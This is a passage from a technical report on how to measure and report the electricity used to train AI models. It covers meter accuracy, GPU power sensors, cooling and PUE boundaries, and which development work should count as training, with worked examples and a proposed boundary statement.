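At Levels 2 and 3, an operator can make up for less accurate meters by using several of them. Each must cover an equal share of the system and be accurate to within 3%. The operator divides the error of one meter by the square root of the number of meters, so four 2% meters or nine 3% meters meet the 1% requirement for Level 3.

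This works only if the errors are independent, so that high readings on some meters offset low readings on others. Meters from one factory may share a design fault or a bad calibration. If all nine read 2% high, their average is also 2% high, and adding more meters with the same fault wouldn't reduce the error. For example, the power supplies in Meta's cluster read too high. TOP500 states that it assumes the errors are independent but doesn't ask operators to show that they are.

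Extrapolating from a single meter can give a misleading total. In *A Power-Measurement Methodology for Large-Scale, High-Performance Computing*, Scogland, Steffen and colleagues describe an early test on SuperMUC, in which the power of all 9,288 servers was estimated from one outlet that fed eight of them. This gave 2,468 kilowatts. Extrapolating from 192 outlets that fed 1,180 servers, with the same type of meter, gave 2,793 kilowatts, or 13% more.

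The meters are a more likely cause of this gap than differences between servers or in the parts of the run measured. They were accurate to 5% for voltage and 5% for current, so the power reading for one outlet could be wrong by about 10%, while errors across 192 outlets would partly cancel. Differences between servers explain little of the gap, since a variation of 2.5% gives an error of only about 2% for a sample of eight. The two figures cover different parts of the run, but power was fairly steady throughout.

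SPEC has stricter requirements. A power analyser's total uncertainty must be below 1% for alternating current and 1.5% for direct current. A laboratory must have calibrated it within the past year against a standard traceable to a national metrology institute, such as NIST in the United States.

The uncertainty also depends on the analyser's range setting. In one of SPEC's examples, an analyser with a 400-watt range has an error of 0.25% of the range plus 0.4 watts, or 1.4 watts. That is 0.7% of a 200-watt load, but would be 2.8% of a 50-watt load. Many analysers can change range automatically, but SPEC forbids this because an analyser can lose data while switching. For AI training, the fixed range has to cover peak power, so readings will be less accurate when the accelerators pause.

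SPEC designed these rules for much smaller machines. According to SPEC's *PTDaemon Interface*, the page that lists accepted analysers, they have worked well in tests on ordinary servers with one to four processors. SPEC also bans external current sensors, which rules out a common way to meter large circuits. Putting such an analyser on each of 2,000 AI servers would be impractical, but a developer could reasonably do so for 35 chosen at random.

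### Losses in the power supply

TOP500 calls for the meter to be upstream of the power supplies, so that the reading includes their losses. Scogland, Steffen and colleagues report that on Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, 93.3% of the incoming power remained after conversion to direct current. At the same efficiency, a meter placed after the conversion would read only 7.93 kilowatts for an AI server drawing 8.5 kilowatts.

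Level 1 lets operators correct for this with the manufacturer's data. If the data sheet gave an efficiency of 96%, the corrected figure would be 8.26 kilowatts, still 2.8% too low. Level 2 requires the operator to test one of the machine's own power supplies. At both levels the correction may vary with the load, which is important in AI training because the load changes so much. Level 3 requires a second meter upstream, with a reading at least every five minutes.

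SPEC advises against comparing results from servers that run on alternating current with results from those that run on direct current. A data centre that supplies direct current has already converted it from alternating current elsewhere, and the benchmark doesn't capture the energy lost in that conversion. AI developers whose racks use different supplies would need to agree to measure at a common point upstream of the conversion.

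The best place for a meter may also be under someone else's control. A third party managed the building that housed Mira, and the laboratory couldn't readily get the data from the building's meters. Scogland, Steffen and colleagues describe this as the hardest part of following the methodology there, harder than any technical problem. Developers who rent their clusters are likely to have the same trouble.

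### Sensors built into accelerators

Modern data-centre GPUs measure their own power. Anyone with access to the server can read the measurements from Nvidia GPUs with the nvidia-smi command or NVML, the software library beneath it. These readings are free and cover every accelerator, so they are the obvious basis for an energy account.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the readings on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation listed an accuracy of within 5 watts, but the measured errors were about 5%, which is 35 watts for an H100 at its rated 700 watts. The likely cause is the small resistor that each card uses to measure current, because its exact resistance varies from card to card. Part of the 5% may have come from the external meter, whose current readings had a rated accuracy of half an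 ampere, or 4% at a typical 12.5 amperes.

They also found that the A100 updates its power reading ten times a second, but each reading covers only 25 of the preceding 100 milliseconds. The H100 does the same when the user asks for instantaneous power. Uncorrected readings for nine short programs were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each program with small delays and correcting for the sensor's lag reduced the error to about 5%.

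Over a 60-day run, the timing errors would mostly average out, but calibration errors might not. If the calibration errors of 16,000 accelerators were independent, a 5% error on each would shrink to 0.04% for the total. But in Yang and colleagues' test of nine programs, both GPUs read about 5% low. Two GPUs are weak evidence about a whole cluster, but they are a good reason not to assume that the errors cancel. If all the accelerators in the invented run shared a 5% error, their total would be off by about 690 megawatt-hours.

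Later tests suggest that the choice of software also affects accuracy. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a server with four H100s to a calibrated laboratory analyser while it trained small image models. For single passes through the data, energy figures from nvidia-smi correlated with the analyser's at only 0.64, because the command often returned too few samples. Reading NVML directly raised the correlation to 0.99.

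For complete training runs, both methods reached a correlation of 0.99, but a sensor that always reads 10% low can still correlate perfectly. On one GPU, nvidia-smi consistently read low, with a median error of 8.3 watt-hours on runs that typically used 67 watt-hours, or about 12%. Kocher and colleagues had to isolate the GPU by subtracting an estimate of the rest of the server's energy use, so some of the error may come from that estimate.

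Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, built an external sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second. An Nvidia workstation card's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with the sensor's but missed brief dips, while an AMD card's matched them closely. There is less evidence on AMD's data-centre accelerators. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) is among the first studies to examine their on-chip sensors together with other sensors in the same server.

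NVML also keeps a running total of each GPU's energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this total as its main measure because the ordinary power reading is averaged over one second, which blurs short events. For a long training run, a running total has the same advantages as a Level 3 meter, but it doesn't correct for a badly calibrated sensor.

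### What the sensors leave out

An accelerator's sensor covers at most its own circuit board. Developers can add readings for the ordinary processors and memory, but these still leave out the fans, solid-state drives, main circuit board, and losses in the power supplies and voltage regulators, according to *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026). On Kocher and colleagues' server, the unmeasured power was 783 watts when idle and 941 watts under a heavy processor load. Both figures exceed the rated power of one of the server's H100s.

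CodeCarbon, a popular tool for estimating the emissions of computing, gave an estimate 10.3% below the analyser's reading on that server. It was that close partly by accident. It used a figure of 750 watts for memory that drew 12, and this error offset most of the power drawn by the equipment it left out.

The same command can also report the power of different equipment on different products. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading included the processor and probably its memory. A developer who added a separate processor reading would count the processor's power twice.

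Developers could correct for much of this by calibrating the built-in sensors against external meters. Enskat and Wiesner compared GPU readings with the power of the whole server for two GPU models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a constant added for the rest of the server. A developer could put external meters on 35 random servers, work out this relationship and apply it to the sensor logs of all 2,000.

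Suppose a server's measured power is 2.5 kilowatts plus 1.25 times the total reading for its eight GPUs. When the GPU total is 4.8 kilowatts, the server draws 8.5 kilowatts, or 1.77 times as much. When the GPUs are waiting and their total is only 1.2 kilowatts, the server draws 4.0 kilowatts, but multiplying the GPU total by a fixed 1.77 would give just 2.1. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar fixed factor, 1.74, for Olmo 3.

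The constant part can vary, and on Kocher and colleagues' server it rose from 783 to 941 watts. It depends on what the ordinary processors and fans are doing, so the developer would have to repeat the calibration for each stage of training and for each group of servers with a different job.

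## Which equipment counts, and whether cooling is included

Even calibrated meters on every server don't measure equipment on other circuits. In AI training, that equipment includes network switches, storage, pumps and chillers, and its share of the electricity depends partly on how the servers are built. The working group behind the Green500 methodology encountered this problem in 2011, when it surveyed the power figures that supercomputer sites had submitted. Scogland, Steffen and colleagues report that one difficulty was separating the computer from the building, since fans, power supplies and liquid cooling could count as part of either.

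### What each protocol counts

The Green500 rules require operators to count more equipment at each level. The table compares them with SPEC's methodology and with MLPerf's training tests.

| Equipment | Green500 Level 1 | Green500 Level 2 | Green500 Level 3 | SPEC | MLPerf Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute servers and their fans | metered | metered | metered | metered | metered |
| Network | metered or estimated | metered or estimated | metered | metered if part of the tested system | metered or estimated |
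| Separate storage and control servers | not required | metered or estimated if used | metered if used | metered if part of the tested system | left out |
| Self-contained liquid cooling | not required | metered or estimated | metered | metered if on the system's own power cords | left out |
| Building chillers, pumps and cooling towers | left out | left out | left out | left out | left out |

Server fans count at every level because they share the server's power supply. TOP500 doesn't explicitly exclude the building's chillers, but the only cooling on its equipment list is internal, such as fans and self-contained liquid systems. Many AI clusters have cabinet-sized units that pump coolant to a row of racks, and it is unclear from the wording whether these count as internal. Reporting the coolant temperature is optional.

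At Levels 2 and 3, storage counts if the workload uses it. Linpack barely uses storage, but a training run reads data throughout and saves checkpoints. In the invented run of 16,000 accelerators, the servers drew 17.0 megawatts and the network and storage together drew 1.5 megawatts. If storage drew 0.4 megawatts, Level 1, which leaves storage out, would give 18.1 megawatts and Level 3 would give 18.5. A developer at Level 2 without a meter on the storage would have to enter its maximum specified power. If that were 0.7 megawatts, the total would be 18.8 megawatts, and metering the storage would lower it by 0.3.

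Measurements of SuperMUC show how much the extra equipment can matter. The Level 1 estimate, taken from a single outlet, was 2,468 kilowatts, while the Level 3 measurement of the same Linpack run was 3,019. Of the 551-kilowatt difference, about 325 came from metering more servers and 75 from adding the network. The other 151, or 5% of the Level 3 figure, covered storage, control servers, losses in power distribution, and the machine room's water pumps and heat exchangers, along with any disagreement between the meters. The efficiency score was 1,055 megaflops per watt at Level 1 and 855 at Level 3. The Green500 responded by requiring a Level 1 figure from every site, even one with a better measurement, so that its main list compared figures measured at the same level.

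SPEC excludes the power used by air-conditioning and liquid-cooling plant. Its June 2025 rules state that this makes air-cooled and liquid-cooled machines hard to compare, and call for full disclosure of the cooling method. The exclusion also lets a tester cheat by chilling the machine. Cold chips leak less current and their fans can turn more slowly, so the measured power falls, while the power used for chilling isn't counted. SPEC therefore recommends a minimum temperature, such as 20°C, for the air or liquid entering the machine. The tester places an air sensor within 50 millimetres of the coolest inlet and reports the lowest reading. No maximum is needed, because warm air or water only raises the measured power.

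For liquid-cooled machines, SPEC would also like to record the coolant's flow rate and pressure, from which a tester could calculate the pumping power. For example, if 10 litres of water a minute pass through a server and lose one bar of pressure, moving the water takes about 17 watts, and a pump with 50% efficiency draws about 33. That flow could carry away 10 kilowatts of heat while warming by about 14°C. Laboratories have instruments for these measurements, but there is no common way to send the readings to benchmark software. SPEC hopes that suitable instruments will become widely available, though their readings would still not account for the energy the chillers use.

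MLPerf does not yet have a method for measuring the energy used by cooling or by separate storage servers. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge that this treats machines unequally, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans but not the data centre cooling that a liquid-cooled server relies on. This affects the results from Sustainable Metal Cloud's immersed servers, for which Firmus claims about 30% better performance than air-cooled H100 systems. In a separate announcement, Firmus says immersion removes the need for server fans. Some of the advantage is surely real, but the comparison includes the fans in the air-cooled systems and probably omits the pumps that replace them in the immersed ones. Firmus also published an estimate for its whole data centre, but MLCommons did not verify it.

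### Moving the fans out of the server

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two servers with eight H100s each. One had eight fans, while the other had four fans and liquid piped to its chips. The air-cooled server averaged 6.3 kilowatts while fine-tuning five language models, and the liquid-cooled one averaged 5.2. The GPUs in the liquid-cooled server ran cooler and drew about 160 watts less in total, which explains only a seventh of the gap. Latif and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fans. The servers' CPUs also differed by 80 watts in rated power, which is too little to explain the remaining gap.

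They did not meter the building's pumps, chillers or other cooling equipment, but regard the saving at the server as a lower bound on the total. This is plausible, since the building has less heat to remove, but a server meter can't confirm it.

Suppose each of the 2,000 servers in the invented run uses 1 of its 8.5 kilowatts for fans, and the developer replaces the fans with pumps on the building's circuits. The table shows the result if the pumps draw as much power as the fans did, and if they draw a tenth as much, with the rest of the building's overhead unchanged.

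| | Fans in servers | Pumps, same power | Pumps, a tenth of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (MW) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| All computing equipment (MW) | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Building overhead (MW) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Whole site (MW) | 21.3 | 21.3 | 19.5 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

In the second column, the site uses the same amount of electricity as before. But a developer who reports only the computing equipment's energy can lower the reported 60-day total from 26,640 to 23,760 megawatt-hours. Its efficiency rating then rises by 12%, while the site's PUE gets much worse.

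The third column is more realistic. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, estimate that the pumps for an advanced liquid-cooling loop would draw 50 to 100 watts for every 10 kilowatts of computing equipment. With such pumps, the site's electricity use falls by 8.5%, although the reported figure falls by 10.8%. Its PUE still rises from 1.15 to 1.18, so an operator who looked only at PUE would reject a change that saves about 2,600 megawatt-hours over the run.

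An operator can also improve PUE by shifting the work of moving air from the room's cooling equipment to the servers. DatacenterDynamics' *Defining energy efficiency better than PUE does* describes replacing a room's air handlers with overhead cooling coils and leaving the servers' own fans to move all the air. The fans then use more electricity, but that electricity counts as computing energy.

### ITUE and TUE

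In *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013) proposed two ratios to deal with this. They were concerned that supercomputer suppliers were moving cooling and power equipment into or out of the machine. Their first ratio applies the idea of PUE inside the computing equipment, and the second combines it with PUE:

ITUE = energy supplied to the computing equipment ÷ energy that reaches its computing components

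TUE = ITUE × PUE = total energy of the site ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

ITUE stands for IT-power usage effectiveness and TUE for total-power usage effectiveness. Fans, power supplies and voltage regulators inside a server all raise ITUE. Suppose that each server in the invented run loses 0.8 kilowatts in its power supplies and regulators, and that the network and storage count as computing components. The fans use 2.0 megawatts and the losses total 1.6 megawatts, which leaves 14.9 of the 18.5 megawatts for computing.

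| | Fans in servers | Pumps, same power | Pumps, a tenth of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITUE | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| TUE | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.31 |

TUE doesn't change when the same power moves across the boundary, and it improves when the site uses less power. However, *How Can Datacenters Join the Smart Grid to Address the Climate Crisis?* (2021) uses the whole facility's power as the numerator of ITUE. Multiplying that ratio by PUE to get TUE counts the building's overhead twice, and would turn a TUE of 1.43 into 1.64.

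A bigger difficulty is measuring the energy that reaches the components. *ITUE Jaguar* reports that when Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the ratios on its Jaguar supercomputer, staff could monitor power only for whole cabinets. AI developers have sensors on their accelerators, but they would need to estimate the losses and fan power in each type of server.

TUE also counts electricity that chips lose through leakage as computing. Suppose the operator raises the water temperature, which saves 0.3 megawatts of cooling but makes the computing components draw 3% more power. The site's power rises by about 0.15 megawatts, yet TUE falls from 1.43 to 1.40. Zhang and colleagues modelled this trade-off using GPU power measured during training. For a system with evaporative cooling, total energy was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, but PUE kept falling as the water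 got warmer. Because either ratio can fall while total energy rises, neither can replace a total in megawatt-hours.

### Using an annual PUE for one run

A developer without building meters will probably multiply its computing energy by the operator's PUE. For 2024, Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centres and Amazon 1.15, while Microsoft reported 1.16 for the year to June 2024. With these figures, the invented run's whole-site total would be between about 29,000 and 30,900 megawatt-hours. The operators' figures cast doubt on the statement in *Cooling Matters* that cooling takes 30 to 50% of a data centre's energy, because even 30% would mean a PUE of at least 1.43.

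Company averages are a weak basis for estimating the energy of one training run because they cover many buildings of different ages and designs. An annual figure for the site where the run took place is better, but it can still be wrong.

A chiller works harder in hot weather, so a site's PUE varies by season. A site with a PUE of 1.08 in winter and 1.22 in summer might have an annual average of 1.15. Using that average for a 60-day summer run would understate the run's total energy by 1,865 megawatt-hours, or nearly 6%.

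Climate affects comparisons between developers. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid cooling in 19 climate zones, with water at 20 to 50°C. With dry cooling, which evaporates no water, PUE ranged from 1.07 to 1.19, a difference of about 3,200 megawatt-hours for the invented run. All the modelled sites had the same very efficient electrical equipment, so real sites would vary more. *Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* (2023) criticises PUE for not reflecting the weather. That objection applies to ranking operators' skill, but an energy account should include the extra electricity a hot climate requires, since the site used it.

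PUE also depends on how full the building is, because some equipment uses nearly the same power at any load. Suppose a building's overhead is 1 megawatt plus a tenth of the computing load. Its PUE is 1.15 with 20 megawatts of computing and 1.30 with 5. New AI sites often open in stages, so an annual figure may combine months when the halls were half empty with months when they were full.

In a shared building, the site's average PUE may not match that of any tenant. Suppose the invented run's equipment needs 1.85 megawatts of overhead, for a PUE of 1.10, while older air-cooled servers in the same building draw 6.5 megawatts and need another 2.6 for overhead. The site's PUE is then 1.18. Using it for the training run would add about 2,080 megawatt-hours of cooling and losses caused by the older servers.

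If a run uses several sites, the developer has to multiply the energy used at each site by that site's PUE before adding the results. With 20,000 megawatt-hours at a PUE of 1.10 and 6,640 at 1.30, the total is 30,632 megawatt-hours. Multiplying all the energy by the simple average PUE of 1.20 gives 31,968, which is 4% too high.

The best remedy is to use the building's meter readings from the weeks of the run. If an operator can't provide them, a monthly PUE for the hall that housed the cluster would remove most of these errors.

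### Counting cooling or reporting it separately

A total meant to show how much electricity a model's training used should include cooling, because the utility must supply the chillers as well as the chips. If the total covers only the servers, developers can report less energy by moving equipment out of them. MLCommons writes that fully understanding an AI system's power efficiency requires measuring its cooling too.

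Yet MLPerf leaves PUE out of its results. Tschand and colleagues explain that PUE describes the building instead of the machine, and that nobody could practically verify the figures from many submitters. They also worry that an efficient building could hide an inefficient machine. For example, a server that uses 100 kilowatt-hours for a task at a PUE of 1.30 and one that uses 118 at a PUE of 1.10 both use about 130 kilowatt-hours in total. A buyer who plans to install the servers in an existing building needs to know that the first is more efficient.

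Whether to include cooling depends on the figure being reported. An energy account should include it, listed separately so that readers can subtract it. An efficiency rating should leave out chillers and cooling towers, because their energy use depends heavily on the weather. But MLPerf's present boundary is too narrow even for a rating. It should include all the fans and pumps that carry heat from the chips to the building's main water loop, whichever electrical circuit powers them. For air-cooled servers, that would add the fans in the room's air handlers. Moving fans out of a server would then improve its rating only if the fans that replaced them used less power.

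This would require submitters to divide up the power of shared pumps and air handlers, which is awkward. But liquid-cooling pumps use so little power that even a cautious estimate should add little to a submitter's reported power. At 100 watts for every 10 kilowatts, they would add 1%. MLPerf could let submitters use the pumps' maximum specified power, as TOP500 does for unmetered equipment. It would also need to adopt SPEC's minimum inlet temperatures, or submitters could still shift cooling work to the chillers, which remain outside the boundary.

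### A boundary statement for a training run

A single phrase such as "including cooling" is too vague. Even "liquid cooled" describes only how heat leaves the servers. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that the building might then release it through a cooling tower or by other means, and these use different amounts of electricity and water. A developer should instead list the energy of each group of equipment and how it obtained the number. For the invented run, the statement might look like this:

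| Equipment | Energy (MWh) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including fans and reserved spares | 24,480 | server meters |
| Network, storage and control servers | 2,160 | rack meters |
| Pumps, air handlers, chillers and towers | 2,800 | building meters, divided by share of heat |
| Transformers, batteries and other conversion losses | 1,000 | difference between site and rack meters |
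| Lighting and other building use | 196 | share of the building's total |
| Whole site | 30,636 | sum of the above |

A reader could use the first two lines to compare computing equipment, or the last line to see the demand on the electricity supply. The statement should also estimate how much of the energy in the first line went to fans. In the worked example, the fans used 2,880 megawatt-hours, and readers need that figure to compare the run fairly with one on liquid-cooled servers.

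Allocating cooling energy by share of heat works better than allocating it by floor area or number of racks, because cooling equipment exists to remove heat. For a liquid-cooled cluster, the operator can calculate the heat from the coolant's flow rate and the difference between its inlet and outlet temperatures. The statement should give those temperatures, the type of cooling, the location and the dates. If the developer used a PUE for any line, it should say which buildings and months the PUE covers.

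#### Batteries

SPEC requires proof that a machine isn't running on stored power during the test, and that any main battery is full at the end of each measurement. These requirements are essential for short benchmarks at AI sites with large batteries. A 20-megawatt-hour battery could run the hypothetical cluster's computing equipment for about an hour, so a five-minute test could finish without drawing power from the grid.

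Over a 60-day run, the difference between a full and an empty battery would be less than 0.1% of the total energy. The losses from charging and discharging matter more. If the battery delivers 20 megawatt-hours a day and returns 85% of the energy put into it, it wastes about 210 megawatt-hours over the run. The reported total should include these losses even if the operator installed the battery to protect the grid. The developer can measure them by metering upstream of the battery and correcting for any change in its charge between the start and end of the run.

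#### On-site generation

Some AI data centres have their own gas turbines or solar panels as well as a grid connection, so a single meter at that connection would not measure all the electricity they use. If turbines supplied 8 of the invented site's 21.3 megawatts, the utility's meter would miss 11,520 megawatt-hours, more than a third of the total. The account should add the electricity from every generator on the site to the electricity from the grid, and subtract any that the site exports. SPEC prefers utility power for its tests because electricity from other sources can have distorted waveforms, which many analysers measure incorrectly. A developer with its own turbines should therefore check that its meters can measure such waveforms correctly.

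The energy in the turbines' fuel should be reported separately from the electricity they generate. A gas turbine turns much of that energy into waste heat, but so does a gas power station that supplies the grid. If one developer's total included fuel energy and another's included only delivered electricity, the two totals could not be compared.

#### Reused heat

Some sites supply their waste heat to homes or greenhouses. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses a metric called EUE that rewards this:

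EUE = (processor energy + reused heat) ÷ total energy of the site

A higher EUE is better. If all 14.9 megawatts for computing in the worked example went to processors, EUE would be 0.70 with no reuse and 0.93 if the site supplied 5 megawatts of heat to its neighbours. That heat may well save fuel elsewhere, and a developer can fairly report it. But subtracting it from the energy account would be wrong, because the site would still have drawn 21.3 megawatts.

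## Which computation counts as training a model

Even a complete list of equipment doesn't show which of the jobs run on it count as training the model. Benchmarks don't have this problem because their rules specify the job and exclude whatever the submitter ran beforehand. For example, the energy used in the L-CSC team's tuning trials had no effect on its Green500 score. This exclusion is harmless in an efficiency rating, but the work outside an AI model's final training run can use several times as much electricity as the run itself.

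### From the final run to the whole project

"Training" could mean any of the following:

- the final pre-training run, counting only the steps that led to the released parameters;
- that run plus its restarts, repeated steps and other discarded work, most of which an averaging window captures if it stays open during repairs;
- every stage that led to the released model, including post-training;
- all development, including small-scale experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

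Morrison and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate the training energy of the Olmo 3 family under most of these definitions. The family has models of two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in an Instruct and a Think version.

| What counts as training | Energy (MWh) | Multiple of final pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training runs | 1,727 | 1.0 |
| All final runs, including post-training | 1,947 | 1.1 |
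| All final runs and synthetic data | about 3,980 | 2.3 |
| The whole project | about 12,280 | 7.1 |

They report emissions instead of energy for synthetic data and development, so the last two rows are those emissions divided by their carbon factor of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. They count failed runs as development, so the table has no separate row for discarded work.

All four totals are defensible, and the largest is seven times the smallest. In the hypothetical run of 16,000 accelerators, the choice of which equipment to measure changed the total by a factor of only 1.9. A protocol that specified every meter but did not define "training" would therefore leave the larger source of disagreement unresolved.

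The figure for synthetic data is the roughest. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) generated the data on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and assumed that each half-chip drew 200 watts instead of measuring the power. The published emissions match that assumption only if AI2 also applied the overheads and carbon factor of its Texas cluster to Frontier. Generating the data seems to have used about 2,030 megawatt-hours, slightly more than all the final runs together.

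### Computing outside the final run

Morrison and colleagues divide the GPU-hours on their Texas cluster between final runs and development. Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows the main pre-training run and uses selected data. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

| Stage | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
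|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Mid-training and data mixing took more than a third of the development hours, although the final runs at that stage were small. AI2 had to try many data mixtures to find a good one. Morrison and colleagues expect development's share to keep growing because each added stage has its own settings to test.

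AI2's previous study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, found that development took a much smaller share. Its 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development took a third of the total. Morrison and colleagues later describe that result as about 50% of total computing, apparently because the earlier study reported that development used half as much energy as *training*. Development's share of the energy therefore grew more than they suggest, from 33% to 81%.

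Development's 33% share depends on what counts as a final run. The 913 megawatt-hours for final runs include 84 for six unreleased models that AI2 trained for internal experiments. Counting those six as development raises its share to 40%.

For larger companies, the evidence comes from spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. Their estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their total spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from operation counts, assuming that chips reached 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

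These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out computing on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

Development's share of energy should also be somewhat lower than its share of spending. Denain and Wu note that chips do less work per dollar in experiments than in final runs because they spend more time waiting. A waiting chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. At AI2 the gap was small, with development taking 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy.

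Two very different methods both show that final runs are a minority of development computing. Neither gives outsiders a multiplier they could apply to other companies. AI2's total energy use, excluding synthetic data, was 1.5 times that of its final runs in the earlier study and 5.3 times for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least such a multiplier, which would help if each developer calculated its own.

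### Which model an experiment belongs to

An experiment may improve several models, or none. Denain and Wu had to match each company's spending to models released a quarter later. This is reasonable for a company's yearly total but too crude for a single model. It is also hard to tell from company accounts what counts as training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's reported costs for 2024 include $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and that the distinction is unclear. Since the final runs cost only about $500 million, most of the $3 billion must have paid for something else.

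Companies would do better to report their development energy as one annual total, and to limit each model's figure to its final runs, including discarded work and post-training, and the synthetic data made for it. Readers who want to know the total energy used in AI development could then add up the companies' totals without having to assign each small experiment to a model.

Large abandoned runs need stricter treatment. A developer might use 10,000 megawatt-hours on a run, find that the model has stopped improving, and start again from random weights. If it could relabel the first run as research, it could leave that energy out of the model's account. The account should therefore list every abandoned run above a fixed size, perhaps a twentieth of the final run's energy, whatever the developer calls it. Smaller abandoned runs can go into the company's total.

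### What the EU counts

The EU already has rules for counting training computation, because its AI Act uses the number of operations as a sign of what a model can do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations may count as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. An annex of the Commission's guidelines covers training computation (European Commission, 2025).

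The news site PPC Land summarises the rule as covering all computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under that wording, an experiment that only helps engineers choose a setting would not seem to count. An abandoned run probably wouldn't either, since none of its updates survive in the released model. For Olmo 3, the rule would cover roughly the final runs and synthetic data, which used about a third of the project's energy.

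Leaving out dead ends makes sense when judging a model's capability, but they still use electricity. An energy protocol could follow the EU's treatment of synthetic data and require a separate total for development. According to PPC Land, providers above the higher threshold must report both the number and how they calculated it, and an energy protocol could require the same.

### Distilled models and shared bases

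Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model's output. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that, under the EU guidelines, the small model's count includes the operations used to train the larger one. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules by releasing only distilled copies of a powerful model.

If energy accounts are to be added together, a model's total should not include the energy used to train the model it was derived from, because that energy would be counted more than once. Suppose training a large model takes 30,000 megawatt-hours, and the developer distils four small models from it using 500 megawatt-hours each. The electricity used is 32,000 megawatt-hours, but if each small model's account includes the original's energy, the five accounts add up to 152,000. The developer should report 500 megawatt-hours as each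 small model's own energy and list the 30,000 separately as inherited. A company that downloads another developer's model and continues training it should do the same.

The energy used in distilling from a competitor's model is harder to account for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Generating those replies used electricity in the data centres that serve Claude, where MiniMax has no meters, so in practice a developer in its position could report only which model it used and how many tokens it obtained.

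Several released models may also share one base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the base took 1,515 megawatt-hours, the Think version another 98, and the Instruct version another 6.

| Treatment of the base | Think (MWh) | Instruct (MWh) | Sum (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full base in each account | 1,613 | 1,520 | 3,133 |
| Base divided equally | 856 | 763 | 1,619 |
| Base reported once, separately | 98 | 6 | 1,619, including the base |

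Dividing the base model's energy equally among its versions gives the right total, but each version's figure would change whenever the developer released another. A third version would cut each share of the base from 757 megawatt-hours to 505, although the earlier training had not changed. Reporting the base once avoids this. Denain and Wu similarly avoid counting a base twice when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version.

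One stage in the base is a borderline case. AI2 trained it twice, at two learning rates, and merged the resulting models, so both runs count as final. If AI2 had kept only the better model, the other run would have counted as development, although it would have used the same 12.4 megawatt-hours.

### Text generated during training

Because generating answers for reinforcement learning resembles serving customers, a developer might classify it as inference and leave it out of the training total. For Olmo 3 32B Think, that would remove 86 of the 98 megawatt-hours used after the shared base. It would also hide much of the energy used to teach a model to reason at length. The Think version's own post-training used 17 times as much energy as the Instruct version's, but the ratio falls to six if generation is excluded.

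Morrison and colleagues found that the energy use came mainly from the amount of text generated. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the model wrote new ones throughout the training. Generating them should count as training because AI2 did so only to improve the model. By the same test, the electricity used for a customer's conversation counts as inference even if the conversation later becomes training data, because the operator would have used that electricity anyway.

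### Dividing the energy of a shared cluster

It is harder to meter the energy used for training separately when the same site also runs models for customers. A site may also have several tenants. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

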